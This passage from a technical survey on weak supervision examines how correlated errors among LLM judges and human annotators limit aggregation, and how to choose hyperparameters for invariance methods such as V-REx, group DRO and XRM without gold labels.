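| Nine who favour long answers, one careless | 2.4 | 0.15% | 100% |

The two panels look almost the same on both measures, but only the second contains the comparison that reveals the bias. The third column also shows why counting unanimous mistakes can understate a shared bias. All ten judges in the first panel are biased in the same direction, but on most answers at least one of them happens to give the true label. The same could be true of Kohli's judges, so they may share a bias even though at least one of them is usually right.

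A more useful test would measure how strongly each suspected cue, such as length, affects each supervisor's labels. None of these studies reports these measurements for a whole panel.

### Numerical estimates and forecasts

Numerical answers show the direction of an error as well as its presence. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 open-weight models 529 questions that call for a rough estimate and measured the errors in powers of ten. Every model overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Even after they removed this trend, the models' average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.69.

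Asking one model the same question repeatedly helped very little because its answers varied independently around the same wrong value. Combining 30 answers reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, compared with at least 74% if the answers had been unbiased as well as independent. Thirty answers from one model were equivalent to 1.1 independent answers. Thirty answers from different models, with the average correlation between models, would be equivalent to about 1.65.

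In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 models with independent errors. Leaving out events whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training raised the correlation slightly, to 0.78.

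This figure overstates how much the models share mistakes. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every forecaster's error therefore includes the part of the outcome that nobody could have predicted. If the events were fair coin tosses and two forecasters gave 50% plus independent mistakes of about 20 percentage points, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86.

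The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the probability of events by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points. Their mean squared error was about twice that of the human crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus. Much of that error was therefore avoidable, although the crowd could follow the news while a question was open.

### Human annotators and forecasters

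Kohli reports 5.8, 4.8 and 4.0 effective votes for people on the first three tasks, about twice as many as for the models. These figures correspond to error correlations of about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.16. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli drew ten at random, treating the annotators as interchangeable rather than following individuals.

This procedure cannot detect a group of people who share a habit, because it discards the record of who gave which label. The comparison also favours people, because the gold label is the answer that most of them gave. If most people make the same mistake, that mistake becomes the gold label, and anyone who gives the right answer counts as wrong.

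For example, suppose that people are right 90% of the time on nine-tenths of the items, but a common misconception makes them wrong 90% of the time on the rest. If we measure errors against the majority label, each person has a 10% error rate on every item and the errors are uncorrelated, so nine people count as nine independent votes. If we measure errors against the truth, the correlation is 0.39 and the nine people count as 2.18 independent votes, the same number as Kohli's models. We cannot determine from the data whether real annotators are like this.

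*Multi-annotator Deep Learning* (Herde, Huseljic and Sick, 2023) illustrates correlated errors with eight people who label a photograph of a jaguar. Most of them call it a leopard and outvote the few who know the difference. Annotators who work separately can still make the same mistakes if they share a background. The proposed method learns which annotators behave alike and gives more weight to those whose patterns are unusual. The example does not measure how often correlated errors occur.

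Spiro cites earlier research by Mannes and colleagues that found a typical error correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. That range does not come from the same 568 questions, so it may not be comparable with 0.77. Spiro also compared the biases of the models and the Metaculus crowd across five subject areas. For questions resolved before ChatGPT appeared, the models' biases had a correlation of 0.87 with the crowd's, which suggests that the models may have learned their biases from people. If so, adding people to a panel of models would not expose those biases. But the correlation is based on only five subject areas, and for later questions it was −0.28.

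None of these studies follows individual annotators on questions whose answers are known independently of human opinion, so we do not know whether people share fewer mistakes than models do.

### Difficulty and faulty gold labels

Language models may fail on the same questions simply because some questions are hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise this objection to Kim and colleagues and to Goel and colleagues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. They fitted a statistical model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the question's difficulty as well as the language model's ability. Under this model, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

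Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible description of the questions can explain away any correlation. The measured correlation also depends on which models are compared. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models appeared independent because the analysis attributed their shared mistakes to the difficulty of the questions. The correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies. They conclude that the HELM data are inconclusive, but that the Hugging Face models do share some errors, because these models cluster by developer and family.

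The effect of question difficulty on the labels matters most for training a student. Suppose two panels of nine judges answer yes-or-no questions. In the first panel, every judge answers the easy half of the questions correctly and guesses on the other half. In the second, 10% of the questions are misleading and every judge gets them wrong, while on the rest each judge errs independently one time in six.

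| Panel | Accuracy of each judge | Error correlation | Effective votes | Questions that all nine get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses on hard questions | 75% | 0.33 | 2.5 | 0.1% |
| Falls for the same traps | 75% | 0.33 | 2.5 | 10% |

A student can learn a pattern from the traps but not from the guesses. Jo and colleagues' method doesn't separate the two, because it gives every answer option its own difficulty. It therefore treats a wrong option that attracts most models as difficult and doesn't count their agreement on it as excess correlation. That may be the right way to test whether models are unusually alike, but a student trained on their labels would still learn the mistake.

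Some evidence suggests that difficulty is only part of the explanation. Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them and shuffled each judge's errors within each group. If difficulty of this kind were the whole cause, the correlation would have survived, but it fell from 0.39 to 0.06. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions. However, a question can be hard for models even when people agree on the answer.

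Faulty gold labels are a more serious problem for some of the figures. If a gold label is wrong, every model that knows the right answer appears to make the same mistake. HELM's questions come from the MMLU test, and *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that a re-annotation flagged errors in 6.25% of the 5,984 questions it could match.

If 6.25% of HELM's questions have faulty labels and two models know the right answer to all of them, both will be marked wrong on those questions for giving the same answer. A pair marked wrong together on 22% of all questions, as the Google and Writer models were, would then agree on about 52% of their apparent errors even if they chose at random on the others. Kim and colleagues found 60%. For a more accurate pair, marked wrong together on 10% of questions, the figure would be 75%. In the worst case, then, faulty labels could explain most of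 the agreement on HELM and why it rises with accuracy.

Errors in the answer keys are unlikely to explain the other results. Goel and colleagues also found that similarity rises with accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, which does not use MMLU's questions. In the study by Fortuna and Bertalanič, an audit flagged 5.5% of the answers as possibly wrong, and removing them changed the models' average error by only about 5%.

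Kohli's unanimous errors are less clearly errors, since some may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most, and only 5 were in the third where they disagreed least. On average, 35% of people had chosen the panel's answer.

### Choosing supervisors with different errors

Buying models from different companies helps less than one might expect, and the benefit varies between studies.

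| Study | Same company or family | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE*, product data | 0.53 | 0.34 |

With *SynthAVE*'s figures, 21 judges from one family would be worth 1.8 independent votes, and 21 judges from different families would be worth 2.7. But Kohli's three most correlated pairs all combined models from different companies. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of independent votes to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear difference between models of the same family and other models.

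Using another kind of model may not be enough to avoid correlated errors either. Goel and colleagues found early signs that Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture, does little to increase diversity. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built for making decisions and found that their errors were correlated.

In Kohli's panel, changing the prompt or the sampling temperature barely changed the error correlation, but asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Letting models discuss their answers is worse for training across supervisors. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, three rounds of discussion reduced the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the errors the team shared on each question unchanged. A student trained after such a discussion would receive nearly identical labels from every supervisor,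 so it would have almost no differences between them to compare.

Including some less accurate models can make a panel of judges more accurate. Li and colleagues started with their five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. The best replacements raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25% to 56% and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The researchers needed gold labels to find these replacements and measured the gains on the same items, so the gains may be smaller on new items.

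Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 4,928 mixtures of models, simply averaging the models' answers. A mixture's error depended almost entirely on the average accuracy of its members and hardly at all on how correlated they were, and no mixture did significantly better than the most accurate model. Diversity could help more when training across supervisors, since one supervisor without the common bias can be enough to expose it. But a low error correlation alone does not show that a supervisor lacks the bias, because random mistakes also lower the correlation.

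## Choosing hyperparameters without gold labels

A panel with the right mix of supervisors helps only if the training settings, or hyperparameters, suit it. These include the penalty's strength, when the penalty starts, how strongly to regularize the student and when to stop training. Researchers usually choose them by trying several values and comparing the models on correct labels, but weak supervision is supposed to work without those labels.

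In the earlier examples with ten judges, V-REx needed a β above about 3.9 or about 1,300, depending on how the tenth judge treated length. With two judges of unequal accuracy, a strong penalty did harm. Timing and regularization also matter. A penalty that starts too early can produce a constant prediction, and one that starts after the student has begun to memorize its labels has little effect. Depending on these settings, the same code can return the ERM solution, the invariant predictor or a constant.

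### DomainBed's selection rules

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until it specifies how to choose its hyperparameters. In DomainBed, they compare three rules for this choice, using a fifth of each source's data to make it.

The simplest rule pools held-out data from all the training sources and picks the hyperparameters with the highest accuracy on the pooled data. It assumes that the test source resembles the training sources. Leave-one-out validation trains a model on all but one source, tests it on the source left out, and repeats this for every source. It then retrains on all the sources with the hyperparameters that had the best average. This assumes that training and test sources come from one wider population of sources. The oracle rule uses held-out data from the test source itself. To limit the use of test data, DomainBed evaluates each method on those data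 only 20 times, once for each combination of hyperparameters, and rules out early stopping.

The table gives test accuracy (%) from the first version of the study, which did not include V-REx.

| Selection rule | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST | Group DRO, Colored MNIST | ERM, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets | Group DRO, all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled held-out data | 52.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 |
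| Leave one source out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 32.2 | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 |
| Oracle | 58.5 | 70.2 | 61.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 |

On Colored MNIST, IRM matches ERM when hyperparameters are selected by the pooled rule and beats it by 12 points when they are selected by the oracle. That lead puts IRM first on average across all seven datasets, although ERM averages 70.7% on the other six and IRM about 69%. So IRM can find a better predictor on Colored MNIST, but someone without test data would not have known which settings produced it.

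The pooled rule fails there because colour predicts the label in the held-out data as well as in the training data. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) also reports that the models that did best on held-out data from the training sources often did badly on the test source, probably because the held-out data contained the same spurious cues. On Colored MNIST, leave-one-out validation leaves only one source for training, since one of the three is hidden for the test and another is held out for validation. An invariance penalty then has no second source to compare, so the rule can't show which penalty strength would work when training on both remaining sources.

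### The same rules with supervisors

When supervisors are the environments, each rule has a counterpart. We can validate on the pooled weak labels, on labels from the supervisor the student fits worst, or on labels from a supervisor left out of training. The oracle rule becomes validation on gold labels.

The earlier panel has three supervisors who err together on 10% of inputs and each err alone on a further 5%. In this example, they label separate items, and something in each item, such as its topic, shows which supervisor labelled it. The table compares three candidate students by the percentage of labels each fails to match.

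| Student | Pooled weak labels | Worst-fitted supervisor | Left-out supervisor | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful predictor | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Copies only the shared error | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Copies whoever labelled the item | 0 | 0 | 10 | 15 |

Pooled validation ranks the students in the reverse of the correct order. Validating on a held-out supervisor penalizes the student that copies every supervisor, because that student was not trained on the held-out supervisor's private errors and makes another supervisor's instead. But the held-out supervisor also makes the shared error, so this rule selects the student that copies that error.

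All the supervisors in this example are equally accurate. When they are not, validating on the worst-fitted one favours students that fit noise. If that supervisor answers at random, every student matches about half of its labels, so the choice between students is random too. A careless supervisor can also lead the rule to select a bad student. For example, the accurate and careless judges from the discussion of group DRO have average labels 0.9T and 0.3T + 0.5C, where T is the truth and C is length. The student 0.37T + 0.44C has a largest loss of 0.67, while a student that uses only the truth cannot get below 0.91. The rule therefore selects the first student, which is right half the time.

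Another weakness of leave-one-supervisor-out validation is that a majority of supervisors can outvote a dissenter. In the earlier example, nine judges favour long answers and one favours short ones. Whichever judge we leave out, ERM trains a student that goes by length, which matches 80% of the labels from each of the nine and 20% of the tenth's. V-REx with a strong penalty trains a student that follows the truth as long as the tenth judge is in the training set, and this student matches 70% of the left-out judge's labels. When the tenth judge is left out, the remaining nine are identical, so the V-REx student also learns to go by length and matches 20%. The averages are 74% for ERM and 65% for V-REx, so the rule selects ERM, whose student is right on only half of the answers.

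A second dissenter would allow a better rule. With 18 judges who favour long answers and two who favour short ones, one dissenter can stay in training while the other is held out for testing. V-REx then matches 70% of every left-out judge's labels, while ERM matches only 20% of a dissenter's. ERM still has the higher average, 74% to 70%, but choosing the method whose worst score on any left-out judge is highest selects V-REx.

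### Selection in weak-to-strong studies

On the language datasets, Burns and colleagues trained for at most two passes through the data and used accuracy on held-out weak labels to decide when to stop. On chess puzzles and chat preferences, they trained for a fixed number of passes. They used gold labels to find the best stopping time only as a diagnostic, and they say that this is not a valid method.

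On the language datasets, using weak labels to decide when to stop training achieved only about a third of the gain that gold labels would have. The choice of labels mattered less with the added loss term that rewards confidence. For students much larger than their supervisors, that term cut the advantage of stopping by gold labels rather than weak labels from 0.15 to about 0.05.

Gold labels still influenced the methods. Burns and colleagues checked results against them many times during development, though they held out the largest model and about half of the language datasets. This resembles Krueger and colleagues' suggestion to choose hyperparameters on a separate dataset. One could have the same supervisors label a task with known answers, choose β there, and reuse it on the real task. That works only if the supervisors' skills and biases are similar on both tasks, and the range from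 3.9 to 1,300 shows how much the right β can change when a single judge changes.

Jeon and colleagues chose RAVEN's settings by validation loss, holding out 10% of the data in the image experiments. Their grid for image classification contains 192 combinations of learning rates, warm-up lengths and training times. In a search that large, it matters a great deal whether the loss uses weak or gold labels. Weak labels would favour the combination that best imitates the weak models, while gold labels would make it an oracle search with nearly ten times as many evaluations as DomainBed allows.

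Theory offers some support for early stopping. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves, for a simplified network with abundant data, that at some point in training the student fits all the correctly labelled examples and outperforms its supervisor. But that point depends on the strength of the signal in the data, which nobody knows in advance.

In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) compared choosing hyperparameters with gold labels and with weak labels. They trained models on eight language datasets whose weak labels came largely from simple rules, such as keyword matches, using five methods designed for noisy labels or ordinary weak supervision. Every method outperformed the weak labels it learned from when they chose hyperparameters with gold labels. When they used weak labels instead, the methods barely outperformed those labels, and the chosen models were no better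 than models with random hyperparameters.

They also found that the best time to stop depends on the student's pretraining. A model pretrained on a lot of text fitted the correct labels better than the weak ones early on, and only later began to fit the weak ones more closely. A model pretrained on little text fitted the weak labels faster from the start, so no stopping time would have helped it much.

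### Scores and groups that need no annotation

If weak labels are a poor guide, one can instead measure invariance without labels. Tang and Liu (2024), in *CRIC*, propose a score based on a student's predictions. For each pair of environments, they reweight the inputs of one to resemble those of the other and compare the average predictions. They then divide the squared differences by the same quantity for an ERM model, so ERM always scores 1 and a perfectly invariant representation scores 0.

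A representation that maps every input to zero also scores 0, as Tang and Liu acknowledge, so the score has to be combined with some measure of accuracy. The score is also undefined when all supervisors label the same items. The inputs are then identical across supervisors, so no reweighting is needed and the average predictions agree for every student, including the ERM model, which makes the score zero divided by zero. The variance of the risks on held-out weak labels avoids this problem, but it is zero both for a constant prediction and for a shared error that the student copies perfectly.

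Other methods try to discover the groups that a robust student should be tested on. When the groups are unknown, researchers have to use average accuracy, and *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) cites evidence that this can select much worse models than accuracy on the worst group. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2024) uses an ordinary model's predictions to split the validation data into two environments that differ as much as possible in how features relate to labels. It then selects the settings with the highest accuracy in the worst environment. On datasets with spurious cues, the share of a minority group differed between the two environments by an average of 28.7 percentage points, even though the method used no group labels.

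*Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) also removes the need for annotated groups when tuning the discovery step. Earlier methods found groups from the mistakes of a partly trained model and depended on stopping its training at exactly the right moment. On Waterbirds, the best of these methods reached 79% accuracy on the worst group with perfect timing and 68% without it.

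XRM trains two copies of a network, each on a random half of the data. When one copy confidently disagrees with the label of an example it has not trained on, XRM may change the label to that copy's answer, and the other copy then trains on the changed label. This makes both copies rely increasingly on whatever pattern is easiest to learn. Pezeshki and colleagues choose the hyperparameters that leave the most labels changed at the end of training. They then flag every example whose original label at least one copy gets wrong, and group the examples by label and flag.

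The table gives group DRO's worst-group accuracy (%) with three kinds of groups.

| Datasets | Groups based on the label alone | Groups annotated by people | Groups found by XRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 61.6 | 70.1 | 78.1 |
| All except Colored MNIST | 70.3 | 80.1 | 79.5 |

XRM's advantage over human annotation comes from Colored MNIST, where it raised accuracy from 10.1% to 69.7%. On the other six datasets, it performed about as well as human annotation without requiring any.

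These datasets have mostly correct labels. With weak labels, XRM could remove an error that all the supervisors share, which training across supervisors cannot do. Suppose all ten judges favour long answers and their average label is 0.4T + 0.6C. If the two copies learn to rely on length, they will flag exactly the answers whose labels contradict length. Sorting answers by label and flag then produces the same four groups that we could previously form only if we already suspected length. Weighting these groups equally gives the student 0.73T + 0.27C, which is right on every answer.

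But suppose the judges' average label is 0.6T + 0.4C. The copies now learn the truth, and the flagged answers are the judges' mistakes. Equal weights give 0.27T + 0.73C, which is right on only half of the answers, whereas ERM would be right on all of them. Swapping T and C turns one panel into the other, so we cannot tell from the labels alone whether XRM will help or hurt. Ghaznavi and colleagues' method has the same ambiguity when the validation labels are weak, since its worst environment may consist largely of supervisors' mistakes.

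### How many gold labels are enough

A few gold labels can settle such a choice. Suppose two students answer yes-or-no questions, disagree on a share d of them, and differ in accuracy by g. When we label a random sample, the number of gold labels needed to pick the better student 95% of the time is about

n ≈ 2.7 · (d − g²) / g²

If the students are 80% and 75% accurate and disagree on 15% of questions, this is 2.7 × 0.1475 / 0.0025, or about 160. Most of these labels don't help us compare the students, because where the students agree, they are both right or both wrong. If we run both students on unlabelled questions and obtain gold labels only where they disagree, about 23 labels are enough. The table repeats the calculation for other gaps in accuracy, keeping the disagreement at 15%.

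| Gap in accuracy | Gold labels, random questions | Gold labels, only where the students disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 38 | 5 |
| 5 points | 160 | 23 |
| 2 points | 1,010 | 150 |
| 1 point | 4,060 | 610 |

Comparing more students takes more labels, because each extra student could win by luck. With 20 students, a 5-point lead for the best one, and the same rate of disagreement, a random sample of about 460 is enough.

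Labelling the inputs on which candidate students disagree is especially useful when the supervisors share a rare error. If all the supervisors err on one input in 10,000, a random gold set needs about 30,000 items to have a 95% chance of containing one such input. But if one candidate copies the error and another is always right, they disagree only on those inputs, and a single gold label is enough to choose between them. This requires that one candidate already avoids the error and that someone can correctly label an input that every supervisor got wrong.

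Gold labels used to choose hyperparameters might be more useful as training data. Zhu and colleagues found that the benefit of gold labels for choosing hyperparameters levelled off at about 30 per class. On most of their classification tasks, a model trained only on gold labels needed 10 to 20 per class to overtake one of the best weakly supervised methods, which used the same gold labels to choose its hyperparameters. Training on both weak and gold labels worked better still when gold labels were very scarce. The simplest way to do this, fine-tuning on the weak labels and then on the gold ones, did about as well as the sophisticated methods. With 50 gold labels per class, training on both kinds added less than one percentage point over gold labels alone on six of the eight datasets.

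*Stronger Than You Think* (2025) counts weak supervision as useful only if it significantly outperforms a model trained on the validation labels. Any experiment that tunes IRM, group DRO or V-REx on gold labels should include the same baseline. The result of this comparison may differ on harder tasks, because a pretrained model can learn to classify news stories by topic from a handful of examples but may need far more to learn to judge a proof.

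Burns and colleagues found further evidence that weak and gold labels work well together. A linear classifier trained with gold labels on a large model's internal features reached an average accuracy of 72%. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%. Fine-tuning the whole model on gold labels reached 82%. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the correct answer easier for a linear classifier to extract from the model's features, so a method that needs gold labels only for the last layer could benefit from it.

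The choice of which items get gold labels also affects training. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the final fine-tuning worked best when about half of the gold labels contradicted the weak ones, and it helped much less when more than 70% agreed. Items on which candidate students disagree are a good place to look for such contradictions, so the same search can supply both training and validation data. The two sets must stay separate, because a student tends to match the gold labels it was trained on whether or not it has learned the truth.
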